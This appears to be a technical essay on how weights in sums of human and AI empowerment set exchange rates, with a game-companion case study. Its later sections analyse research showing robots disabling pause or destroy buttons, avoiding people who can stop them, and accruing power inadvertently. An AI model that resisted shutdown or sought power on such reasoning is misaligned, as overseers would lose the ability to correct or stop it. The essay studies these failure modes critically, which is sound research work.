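# Exchange rates and differences of scale in weighted sums of human and AI empowerment

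## Empowerment in bits, and what a weight on it means

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence the world it perceives. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and is measured in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a drive for agents with no particular task. A robot without orders would move towards states in which its actions could make more of a difference. A machine can also compute the empowerment of a human nearby, and several researchers have proposed that a robot or a game character should act to raise a weighted sum of the human's empowerment and its own. The weights set how many bits of influence for the machine make up for one lost bit of influence for the human, and even a weight that looks negligible can determine what the machine does.

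### From a channel to a count of options

In engineering, a channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, perhaps with errors, and its capacity is the most information it can reliably carry. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat the world as a channel whose input is an agent's actions and whose output is the agent's own later sensor readings.

Write A for the action and S for the later reading. The entropy H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) is the average uncertainty about the reading before anyone looks at it, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the agent took. The difference between them, the mutual information I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A), is what the action tells an observer about the reading. This number depends on the agent's habits, since an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing. Empowerment removes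 the dependence by taking the best case over all probability distributions p(a) that the agent could choose its actions from:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

For a horizon of n steps, A becomes a sequence of n actions and S the reading after the last of them.

Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that may prefer to be at the edge of a cliff, where it has the option of jumping, but never jump. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this "potential" empowerment and distinguish it from "effective" empowerment, the information that a particular way of behaving actually transmits. A hiker on a summit with many trails leading down has a lot of potential empowerment even while standing still.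 The weighted sums discussed here add up potential empowerment.

In a deterministic world, every action has one fixed result, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S). Entropy is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, so an agent that can bring about N distinguishable readings has log₂ N bits of empowerment.

In a constructed example, a person has to leave a hall by one of eight doors, each opening on a different room, which gives them 3 bits of empowerment. If someone locks four of the doors, 2 bits remain, and if only one door is left unlocked, the person has zero. Two doors that open on the same room would count once, because the measure counts outcomes, not actions. Noise can make the number of bits fractional. With two buttons and two lamps, a person has 1 bit if each button always lights its own lamp, about 0.53 bits if the wrong lamp lights one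 time in ten, and zero if the lamps light at random.

Each additional bit doubles the number of distinguishable outcomes, so ten bits correspond to 1,024 outcomes and twenty to about a million. In a noisy world this is an effective number, because there is no clean list of outcomes to count. Papers differ in the details of the count. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) let the agent react to what it sees along the way, and they count whole trajectories rather than the end states counted in older work. In deterministic settings, their measure is still a logarithm of the number of distinguishable possibilities. Zero bits means that the agent has no influence it can perceive, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to the agent's death.

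### Human, robot and transfer empowerment

When a human and a robot share a world, several channels run through it. Salge and Polani single out the following:

- human empowerment, E_H, from the human's actions to the human's later sensors;
- robot empowerment, E_R, from the robot's actions to the robot's later sensors;
- transfer empowerment, from one agent's actions to the other agent's later sensors.

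They offer these as rough stand-ins for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, with human empowerment for protecting people, robot empowerment for self-preservation, and transfer empowerment from human to robot for something like obedience. The robot chooses the action in every case, even when the bits measure the human's empowerment. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot harm the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person past.

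How should a robot combine these quantities? Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, whose subject is a computer-controlled companion in a game, multiply the expected value of each kind by a fixed weight, add the results, and have the companion take the action with the largest sum. Salge and Polani also consider a weighted sum, and ask at once whether any non-arbitrary trade-off exists. The two terms that matter most for that question are the human's and the robot's own:

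w_H E_H + w_R E_R

A transfer term adds a further weight and further rates of exchange, which follow the same arithmetic.

### The exchange rate

Suppose an action lowers the human's empowerment by one bit and raises the robot's by x bits. The weighted sum changes by −w_H + w_R x, which is zero when x = w_H/w_R. That ratio is the exchange rate, the number of robot bits that exactly make up for one lost human bit. Decision analysts call this a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002) defines in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a lesser achievement on another.

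With a weight of 0.99 on the human's empowerment and 0.01 on the robot's, the exchange rate is 99 robot bits per human bit. An action that takes one bit from the human and gives the robot 100 changes the sum by −0.99 + 1.00, a gain of 0.01, so a robot that maximizes the sum would choose it. Weights of 99 and 1 would produce the same behaviour, since multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of actions. The rate also stays at 99 however few bits the human has left.

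In terms of options, the human loses half of the outcomes open to them, and in return the number open to the robot grows by a factor of 2⁹⁹, roughly 6 followed by 29 zeros. This protects the human less than the size of the factor suggests. Each switch that a machine can set independently adds one bit and doubles its options, so a hundred such switches are enough to reach that factor.

The same logarithm gives another way to write the objective. If the human has N_H distinguishable outcomes and the robot N_R, then

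w_H log₂ N_H + w_R log₂ N_R = log₂(N_H^(w_H) × N_R^(w_R))

so a robot that maximizes the weighted sum of bits is maximizing a weighted product of option counts. In a product only proportions matter. Cutting a person's outcomes from 1,024 to 512 costs one bit, and so does cutting them from two to one. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which uses a different measure of power but also counts it in bits, describes a fall from one bit to zero as "taking away a person's last binary choice". Most people would probably find that worse than losing half of a thousand options, yet a plain weighted sum charges the same for both.

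It also lets a finite gain in robot empowerment offset a person's loss of all their empowerment. Empowerment cannot fall below zero, so a person with 10 bits can lose at most 10, and at a rate of 99, a gain of 990 robot bits offsets that loss.

### Why levels drop out and ranges do not

A robot that maximizes the sum compares plans, so anything the plans all have in common cancels out. The table shows three hypothetical choices between plan A and plan B, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. In all three, plan A leaves the human with 10 bits and plan B leaves the human with 8, which is a quarter as many outcomes.

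| Robot's bits under A | Robot's bits under B | Sum under A | Sum under B | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,009.90 | 10,007.92 | A |
| 50 | 200 | 10.40 | 9.92 | A |
| 50 | 350 | 10.40 | 11.42 | B |

In the first row, the robot's million bits make up 99.9 percent of either total but don't affect the decision, because they are the same under both plans. In the last row, the robot has a tiny fraction of that number, but its term changes the decision to the plan that is worse for the human.

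Each term's influence on the choice of plan depends on its range, the difference between the highest and lowest values that the robot's available choices can produce. The human's range is 2 bits throughout, while the robot's is 0, then 150, then 300. Suppose one plan gives the human's term its highest value and the robot's its lowest, and a second plan does the reverse. The second plan scores higher exactly when w_R times the robot's range exceeds w_H times the human's, which here requires a robot range of more than 198 bits. With many plans available, the same condition guarantees only that the best plan for the robot scores higher than every plan that leaves the robot's term at its lowest value, whatever happens to the human. The highest-scoring plan may lie somewhere in between, depending on which combinations of the two values are possible.

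The same is true of weighted sums of other things. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters greatly to them, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it does little to distinguish them and should get a low weight. For this reason, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) rejects weights based on a criterion's name and perceived importance, and recommends asking how much the swing from the worst to the best available level matters.

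These guides rescale every criterion to run from 0 to 100, so an analyst has to raise a criterion's weight by hand when its range grows. With raw bits, a larger range increases the criterion's effect on the sum without any change to the weight. In the last row of the table, the human's weighted swing is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and the robot's is 0.01 × 300 = 3.00. On the guides' scale, the nominal weights of 99 percent for the human and 1 percent for the robot are equivalent to about 40 and 60 percent.

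People are not good at correcting for this. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which subjects adjusted their weights to a changed range by less than the theory requires, and there is little reason to expect better of a designer who picks 0.99 because it sounds safe. Published indices that add several indicators together have a related problem. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) measures an indicator's effective importance by the expected reduction in the total's variance if that indicator could be held fixed. In most of the indices it examined, no choice of nominal weights would have given each part its intended importance. The range is more useful than the variance here, though, because variance describes the typical spread and a robot that picks the top plan responds to the extremes.

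### Equal bits, unequal value

Human and AI empowerment are both measured in bits, so they can be compared as amounts of information. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as comparable across very different bodies, with the same formalism covering money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. But a shared unit does not imply that a bit is worth the same wherever it occurs, so the two terms may still need a conversion, and equal weights may not be neutral.

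One bit of empowerment need not always be worth the same, even to one person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a small world in which a human has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The robot can either make a board of seven switches respond to the human while blocking every goal, or freeze the switches and let the human reach whichever goal they have. A robot that maximizes the human's empowerment picks the first option, because it gives the human 9 bits and the second gives only 3.70.

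Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to channel capacity because it has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. In the measure they propose instead, being able to attain whichever of k goals one chooses with certainty is worth log₂ k bits, so the four goals would be worth 2 bits. Capacity still has some use as a proxy. Ji and colleagues prove that in finite worlds a state's empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent there can adapt to an unknown reward, provided that the possible rewards favour no particular direction. This guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and offer almost no ability to adapt.

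Measured empowerment also depends on which sensors the agent is modelled with. An agent with only a position sensor has bits for the places it can reach, and one with a camera also has bits for the views it can get, so whoever models the human's sensors decides which losses are counted. Salge and Polani make this point, and add that a bit of human empowerment should generally count for more than a bit of transfer empowerment from human to robot, but they do not say how much more. Measuring empowerment in bits also doesn't determine whether the human's term should count in the human's favour. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) takes the weighted coupling from the game companion, but has the character minimize the player's empowerment while maximizing its own, to produce an opponent.

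The exchange rate therefore has to combine a value judgement with a conversion of scale. Suppose a designer judges that the human's whole range matters ten times as much as the robot's. Then w_H times the human's range must equal ten times w_R times the robot's range, so the exchange rate has to be 10 × (robot's range ÷ human's range). If the robot's range is 300 bits and the human's is 2, that is 1,500 robot bits for each human bit. The factor of 10 is the value judgement and the factor of 150 is the conversion of scale, which normalization would carry out as a separate step. A designer who gave the human a weight of 0.99 and the robot 0.01 for the same ranges has in effect judged the human's range to matter about two-thirds as much as the robot's.

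## A game companion with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2

Guckelsberger and colleagues built a weighted sum of empowerments into a small game and published the weights, so their companion is a practical example of an exchange rate. They wanted a computer-controlled ally that would behave sensibly in games it hadn't been scripted for, including games with computer-generated levels. They call their principle coupled empowerment maximization. A player pursuing a goal usually benefits from having more options, so a companion that raises the player's empowerment should be able to help without a model of the player's goals.

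They gave the companion three duties, in descending order of importance: keep the player able to play, support the player without getting in the way, and survive so it can keep helping. The test game is a minimal dungeon crawler in which the player moves through rooms and corridors towards a goal. In each round the player acts first, then the companion, then the enemies, which always shoot at or chase the closest character that isn't an enemy. A character can take a step, shoot in the direction it faces, or idle.

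### The policy

For a possible action a, the weighted sum that the companion maximizes is

α_P 𝔼[E_P | a] + α_T 𝔼[E_T | a] + α_C 𝔼[E_C | a]

Here E_P is the player's empowerment (the human term), E_C is the companion's own (the robot term), and E_T is the transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. The formula uses expected values (𝔼) because the companion cannot predict exactly what the player will do next. All three empowerments have a horizon of two actions.

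The transfer term keeps the companion in places from which it can affect the player. In this game that means staying close, although a companion that could unlock doors from a terminal might do better at a distance. The sum includes the player's empowerment because the two characters' sensors do not overlap. Each character senses its own position, rotation and health, but only the identity and relative position of anyone within two squares. The companion cannot sense the player's health, so if it maximized only its own empowerment, it would have little reason to protect the player.

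Guckelsberger and colleagues set α_P to 0.5, α_T to 0.3 and α_C to 0.2. They ordered the weights to match the order of the duties, but chose the values only by experimentation. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had already defined the principle for any number of agents in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, with a plus or minus sign for each of the other agents. For two agents they used weights of α and 1 − α, which makes the exchange rate α/(1 − α), but they tested no values of α.

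### Why a rate of 2.5 can protect the player

The game's exchange rate is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 companion bits for each player bit. This rate works tolerably here because the companion has few bits to gain, though it looks much riskier than a rate of 99.

Suppose a character can step in four directions. With shooting and idling, it has six actions, so two turns allow 36 sequences and at most log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits. This ceiling is a constructed estimate, and the real values are lower because different sequences can end in the same reading. For instance, on open floor with nobody else in view, shooting has no effect, and the 36 sequences lead to only 20 distinguishable combinations of position and rotation, or 4.32 bits. The player and companion share the ceiling because they have the same actions and the same horizon. It also applies to the transfer term, which starts from two of the companion's actions.

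| Term | Weight | Ceiling (bits) | Largest contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.5 | 5.17 | 2.58 |
| Transfer | 0.3 | 5.17 | 1.55 |
| Companion | 0.2 | 5.17 | 1.03 |

If the companion's own term rose from zero to its ceiling, the gain would offset a loss of 2.07 player bits, which cuts the player's options to about a quarter, but not the loss of all 5.17. The transfer term weakens this protection somewhat, since 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.5, so the two lower-weighted terms at their ceilings would together equal the player's. These results depend on the terms being of similar size. If the companion's own empowerment were measured over many more steps than the player's, its ceiling would be higher, and the same weights would protect the player less.

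### The scenarios

In the simplest scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player and the companion is facing the enemy. The companion kills the enemy whenever α_P is above zero, whatever the values of α_T and α_C. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that without the player's term the companion has no access to the player's sensor state, although the transfer term would seem to restore that access. The scenario hardly tests the exchange rate, because any positive weight on the player is enough if the companion loses nothing by shooting.

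In the corridor scenario, the companion does have to give up some of its own empowerment to follow the player. The player leaves a room through a narrow passage, where a character can't move north or south and many of its action sequences end in the same place. A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of the room. With the default weights or a higher α_T, the companion follows the player through the passage. The reported limit for α_T is 0.3.

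In a constructed example where a blocked step does nothing, a character alone in the corridor has six distinguishable outcomes after two turns instead of 20, so entering reduces the companion's own empowerment by 1.74 bits. At a weight of 0.2, this lowers the weighted sum by 0.35. Leaving aside any effect on the player, the transfer term, weighted at 0.3, has to rise by about 1.16 bits to make up for the loss. If α_T were 0.1, it would have to rise by almost 3.5 bits.

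A companion that stays close can block the player's path. Both characters have less empowerment when the companion stands directly beside the player, so their two empowerment terms alone would drive them apart. The transfer term pulls the companion back toward the player, and it settles on the squares diagonal to the player, from which it can go ahead or follow. The paper gives no weight limit for this result.

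In the hardest scenario, the companion and the player are in danger at the same time. If the next shot would only injure the player, the companion first escapes its own attacker and lets the player be shot. It then kills the player's attacker before the player dies, and eventually kills its own attacker. If the player has one health point left and the next shot would be fatal, the companion rescues the player and dies. Guckelsberger and colleagues report this sacrifice for the default weights and for α_P above 0.5.

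The change of behaviour follows from the weighted sum if transfer empowerment drops to zero when either character dies, as it presumably does. When one of the two must die, the companion saves the player if 0.5 E_P is greater than 0.2 E_C, which means E_P must be more than 0.4 times E_C. When the player would survive the shot, fleeing preserves both the companion's own empowerment and the transfer empowerment. At 4 bits each, these add 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 to the sum, so staying is better only if the wound would reduce the player's empowerment by more than 4 bits. The policy can therefore rank the companion's life above the player's health but below the player's life, without any change in the weights.

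### Two modifications that change the bits

Guckelsberger and colleagues made two changes before the companion behaved this way. The weights stayed the same, but both changes altered the number of bits that could be gained or lost, and therefore the effective exchange rate between the terms.

The first problem was that a wounded game character can usually act as well as a healthy one until it dies. An injury therefore reduces empowerment only if the calculation extends far enough ahead to include the death, and the companion protected the player only when its horizon exceeded the player's health. The solution was to make actions less reliable as health falls. An action has its normal effect with probability γ, the character's current health divided by its maximum, and otherwise has the same result as idling.

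In a constructed one-step example with six actions and six different results, a character has 2.58 bits of empowerment at full health, 1.16 at half health and 0.77 at a third. A shot that takes the player from full to half health now lowers the player's empowerment by 1.42 bits, equivalent to 3.56 companion bits at the rate of 2.5. Before the change, the same shot would not have lowered it at all, so the modified companion now also protects the player from non-fatal injuries.

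But the noise also reduces what the companion loses when a wounded player dies. In the same example, a player at half health loses 1.16 bits by dying, equivalent to 2.90 companion bits. A companion at full health has only 2.58 bits to lose, so it still sacrifices itself. If the player is at a third of full health, the equivalent is 1.94 companion bits, and the companion saves itself instead. The published scenario came out in the player's favour, but 0.5 may be the lower limit for α_P there because the player, with one health point, had so few bits to protect.

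The second change was to add a trust function. The companion had treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it tended to keep out of the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues thought this unnatural between allies. The trust function removes from the calculation any player action whose probability of reducing the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero is above a threshold.

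Suppose that a badly wounded companion has 1.2 bits of empowerment and that one of the player's six actions would kill it. Without the trust function, its expected empowerment falls by a sixth, or 0.2 bits, and avoiding that loss outweighs any gain to the player of less than 0.08 bits. With the function, the companion ignores this loss and can stay where it is useful. Guckelsberger and colleagues regard the health noise as a shortcut that a long enough horizon would make unnecessary, but they consider assumptions about the player like the trust function strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

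### The opponent

The 2018 version, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, reverses the sign on the player's term. Its default weights are 0.5 for the opponent's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer, with a horizon of three steps. One bit taken from the player is therefore worth one bit of the opponent's own. With these weights and a ranged weapon, the opponent stays in its half of an arena and shoots the player only if the player comes in. When the designers lower the weight on the opponent's own empowerment to 0.1 (0 in a caption) and set the player's to −1.0, the opponent chases the player. At 0.1, it gives up as many as ten bits of its own empowerment to remove one of the player's.

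In an arena surrounded by lava, an opponent that can push and heal pushes the player into the lava, then heals them enough to keep them alive but never enough for them to reach safety. This behaviour is hard to guess from the signs of the weights alone. The opponent keeps the player alive because a living player under its control adds to its own empowerment while having very little empowerment. If the designers reduce the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, the opponent lets the player die.

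An agent's behaviour also depends on its starting health. In another experiment, the opponent fires turrets at the player from a distance and eventually moves in to attack directly, at the risk of a counterattack. When the opponent has the same weights but starts with one health point instead of two, it stays in place and shoots from there.

### The case for setting weights by trial

Nobody has a theory of how many companion bits a player bit should be worth, and there is a reasonable case for doing without one in a game. A designer who sees the companion stay behind in the corridor knows that α_T is too low. Raising it until the companion follows settles both the value judgement and the conversion of scale, and mistakes along the way lead only to a few lost games. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* treats the weights as a feature, because different settings produce different characters.

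Each scenario tests the weights only against the numbers of bits at stake in that scenario. The default values also equal the two reported limits, 0.3 for following the player and 0.5 for the sacrifice, so there is no known margin if another level gives the companion slightly more to gain. In *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service, Salge says that the team could change the rules of the game and the companion would adapt. The program does recompute the empowerment values from the new rules, but the weights stay as the designer set them.

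Guckelsberger and colleagues warn that their exact configuration "might not work in an arbitrary game" and suggest two remedies. The companion could choose actions primarily for the player's empowerment, and only then for transfer and its own empowerment, which replaces the weights with a strict order. Or a program could evolve the weights over many automatic play-throughs with a general game-playing agent. The second remedy is still trial and error, but with enough trials to expose weights that work in some rooms and fail in others.

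Their own evidence is qualitative and consists of maps of the empowerment values at different positions, descriptions of what the companion did, and videos. They report no success rates. Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), still describes the work on companions and opponents as two qualitative, observational studies.

A master's thesis that Guckelsberger advised at Aalto University, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, later measured how the policy affected a player's score. A search algorithm acted as the player in 39,240 runs on 120 maps, alongside characters with three different settings of the policy. The setting intended to be antagonistic lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random. Supportive behaviour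 did not emerge. The weights may have been wrong for that game, or extra options may have been of little use to that player, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Either way, the result weakens the hope that a companion tuned in a few rooms will be helpful elsewhere.

Several later systems do not tune a weight. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, add an empowerment term to the reward for a shared task without a coefficient, which amounts to a weight of one. This still sets an exchange rate, because their estimate uses natural logarithms and so one unit of task reward counts as much as 1.44 bits of empowerment. Doubling the task reward would halve the relative influence of empowerment.

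*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests an assistant that maximizes the equally weighted sum of a user's and a bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more than with an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids this tradeoff by having each agent maximize either its own empowerment or that of one specified other agent.

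## A scratch on one human against the loss of every robot

The designers of the game companion found its weights by experiment. Salge and Polani look for a better reason to prefer one exchange rate over another. They start with a strict order like the one in Asimov's laws. Human empowerment would come first, and transfer and robot empowerment would only break ties, so no gain in robot bits could make up for any loss of human bits.

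But two plans rarely leave the human with exactly the same empowerment, so a robot that follows the strict order almost always chooses by human empowerment alone and ignores the other two terms. A plan that gives the human an extra thousandth of a bit beats every plan that doesn't, however much the robot loses.

Salge and Polani test the idea with a thought experiment in which a robot can either inflict a minor harm on one person, such as a scratch, or allow the destruction of all the robots on Earth, which are peaceful. A strict reading of Asimov's laws requires it to let the robots be destroyed. They suspect that some harms are so negligible that accepting them would be better. They also point out that the game companion breaks the strict order when it saves itself first, though the player may well prefer losing a life point to losing an ally.

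A weighted sum also favours the scratch, but too easily. Suppose the scratch reduces the person's empowerment by 0.1 bits. At a rate of 99 robot bits per human bit, any gain above 9.9 robot bits justifies it, and the robot could get that gain from anything that widens its own influence, even when no robot is in danger.

### What a robot bit is worth to people

Salge and Polani start with why losing every robot would be bad. People would have no robots to carry out their commands and fewer protectors in an emergency, and rebuilding the robots would take a lot of productive work. All of these would reduce human empowerment, but only later. Salge and Polani argue that people build robots largely to increase their own options. They conjecture that a robot maximizing human empowerment over a long enough horizon would keep itself working and stay responsive to people, without separate terms for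 either. If so, the robot and transfer terms would be proxies for later human empowerment that a short horizon misses.

If that is right, nobody has to choose the exchange rate, because a robot bit is worth whatever it later adds to the human's bits. Salge and Polani give no formula, but a constructed example can supply one. A robot repairs the lift in a building where one resident uses a wheelchair. On any given day, there is a 2 percent chance that the lift breaks, which would cost the resident 3 bits until a technician came the next day. The robot restores those 3 bits at once, and it has 1,000 days of service ahead of it. Its expected contribution is

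0.02 × 3 × 1,000 = 60 bit-days

where a bit-day is one bit of empowerment for one day. (Salge and Polani have in mind a single capacity over a long horizon. Adding up short-horizon empowerment day by day is a simplification.)

Suppose that the robot has 12 bits of empowerment while it works and none if it is destroyed. Each of its bits is then worth 5 bit-days to the resident on average. More generally, let c be the daily chance of a breakdown, b the bits restored, T the days of service and E_R the robot's own bits. If the human loses one bit for D days, the number of robot bits that makes up for it is

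D × E_R / (c × b × T)

This is 0.2 robot bits for a loss of one day and 60 for a loss of 300 days. The robot has only a fifth of those 60 bits, so it could never justify the longer loss by saving itself. If the scratch removes 0.1 bits for five days, the loss is 0.5 bit-days, which is small compared with a robot worth 60.

The derived rate also responds to circumstances that a fixed weight ignores:

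| Situation | Bit-days lost with the robot | Bit-days per robot bit |
|---|---|---|
| Only robot, no replacement for 1,000 days | 60 | 5 |
| Only robot, replacement after 10 days | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| One of two identical robots, each out of order one day in ten | 5.4 | 0.45 |

In the second row, losing the robot is barely worse than the scratch, not counting the work of building its replacement. In the third, the other robot can do most of the repairs, so losing one robot means a loss of 5.4 bit-days, while losing both means a loss of 59.4, eleven times as much. It therefore matters that every robot is at risk in the thought experiment, because no spares would remain.

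Now suppose someone installs a hundred lights inside the robot's casing, and only the robot can switch and see them. They add 100 bits to its empowerment. At a fixed exchange rate of 5 bit-days per robot bit, the lights would be worth 500 bit-days, over eight times as much as all the repairs. At the derived rate they are worth nothing, because they never help the resident.

### Objectives without a robot term

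If human empowerment already accounts for everything useful about the robot, there is a strong case for dropping the robot's own term. A machine doesn't need a separate drive for self-preservation to have a reason to survive. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it's switched off. A robot that maximizes human empowerment has the same kind of reason to survive, as long as its survival helps people.

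Giving the robot its own term gives it a reason to survive even when its survival helps nobody. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a safety mechanism stops the robot whenever a person comes too close. The robot's empowerment then drops to zero, so a robot maximizing its own empowerment would stay away from people because they can stop it.

Researchers have already built assistants whose objective has no term for the robot's own empowerment. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which Polani co-authored, trains an assistant on an ordinary task reward plus a coefficient times the human's empowerment. In a simulated grid, blocks surrounded a person on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. It freed the person to reach the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal succeeded in about half the trials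 when its list of candidate goals was too long or left out the right one. With a short list that included the right goal, it was just as reliable as the first assistant and faster.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot. The rate of successful landings rose from 17 to 33 percent when the copilot's reward included human empowerment, estimated by how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulated futures. To set the weight on human empowerment, Du and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and settled on 0.001. When the coefficient was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a hovering craft is easy to control. Dropping the robot's term had removed the exchange rate between human and robot empowerment, but the reward still needed one between human empowerment and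 the task.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the task reward as well. Their assistant maximizes only the human's effective empowerment (what the human's actual behaviour transmits), summed over time with later steps discounted. They prove that if the discounting is weak enough, this quantity is a lower limit on the human's average reward. The proof assumes a roughly rational human, possible rewards spread evenly over the states of the world, and a world in which every state is reachable. Their assistant scored 91 with a simulated human partner in a cramped kitchen in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, compared with 69 for one that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar objective to coding assistants built on large language models.

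Heitzig and Potham's objective has no robot term either. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, they trained a robot on this objective in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from most of the map. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go.

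These results are good evidence that an assistant can be useful without valuing its own influence. They are much weaker evidence for Salge and Polani's conjecture, because the assistant never has to choose between its own survival and sparing the human a loss in these experiments. Salge and Polani's simulations also don't test that choice for a robot that values only the human's empowerment.

### The pause button and the destroy button

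The closest thing to a test is a small model in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, which aggregates a goal-based measure of power across people and time using a formula that limits trade-offs. The model has one robot, one human and two buttons. The human has y bits of power from other activities while the robot is active, and only x bits while it is paused or after it is destroyed. Each working button adds one bit, because the human can choose whether to press it. The robot decides which buttons work. It expects the human to pause it with some fixed probability at each step and to destroy it with another.

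According to Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, the robot will disable the destroy button for most combinations of these numbers. It will leave the pause button working unless the human is too likely to press the buttons or the robot's help is worth too much. The reasoning resembles that behind the derived exchange rate. A working pause button is worth one bit to the human, but the human loses the robot's help for as long as a pause lasts. When x and y are large, the pause button stays on, by their approximation, if the probability of a pause, multiplied by y − x and by a discount factor close to one, is less than 1. In their simulation, with y at 100 bits and x at 90, the limit on that probability is about one in eleven.

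That limit is probably much too high. Heitzig and Potham's objective puts the number of bits in the exponent of a power of two, but their proof raises the number of bits itself to a power. Redoing the calculation with the objective as defined and its aversion parameters set to 1 gives a limit of roughly 1/(2^d − 1), where d is y − x. A gap of 10 bits lowers the limit to about one in a thousand, so a robot this helpful would disable its pause button in many more situations. For a gap of 2 bits, the limit is about one in three.

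Destruction is worse than a pause because the human can't undo it. It also ends the human's choice about the buttons. To preserve that choice, even a robot that contributed almost nothing would override the human and disable the destroy button if it expected the human to press it often enough.

The model supports part of the conjecture, since self-preservation emerges from an objective that counts only human power, but it also shows why that might be a problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to the general argument that agents with many different goals will resist shutdown, because survival can serve one goal while conflicting with others, such as respect for human preferences. In Heitzig and Potham's model, survival conflicts with the human's interest in having a working button, but that interest stays at one bit while y − x can grow. The lift robot, which adds 0.06 bits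 a day on average, would have no reason to disable its pause button, but a robot that ran a city's transport and power supply might have a very strong reason to do so.

The model also leaves out the main reason people want a destroy button, which is that the robot might turn out to be harmful. This robot is certain that its help is worth more than nothing, and it treats the human's presses as chance events. Heitzig and Potham suggest a possible remedy in an appendix, in which the robot assumes a small probability at each step of becoming corrupted, after which the objective would count human power negatively. That should give it a reason to leave the destroy button working, but they don't rework the proposition with this assumption.

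Removing the robot's term also doesn't limit how powerful the robot becomes. Heitzig and Potham describe one way it might gain power, which they call inadvertent power seeking. A robot might do research to empower people and share everything it finds, but only the robot might understand some of the findings. Its power would then grow faster than theirs. In a footnote, they call it debatable whether this is a problem if human power also grows. With a weight of zero, robot bits no longer make up for lost human bits, but the robot still has no reason to avoid acquiring more bits of its own. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any of the measures they compare would be a safe objective by itself.

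### Whose bits, and how far ahead

Even after robot bits are converted into human bits, the thought experiment requires another exchange rate, this one between people, because the scratch falls on one person while the robots help many others. Such conflicts can be common even when an assistant serves only one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports that such an assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of randomly generated environments, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. People also don't always want more bits. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a couple with fewer options for their holidays, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child.

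The derived rate also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. In the lift example, a robot that looks two days ahead values its repairs at 0.12 bit-days and the scratch at 0.2, so it lets itself be destroyed. At nine days, the repairs are worth 0.54 bit-days and the scratch 0.5, so it accepts the scratch. A discount factor has the same effect. If the robot could serve indefinitely, its repairs would be worth 6 bit-days when each further day is discounted by 1 percent, and 60 when the discount is 0.1 percent. Salge and Polani describe the horizon as the central free parameter, so their proposal seems to replace an arbitrary weight with an arbitrary horizon.

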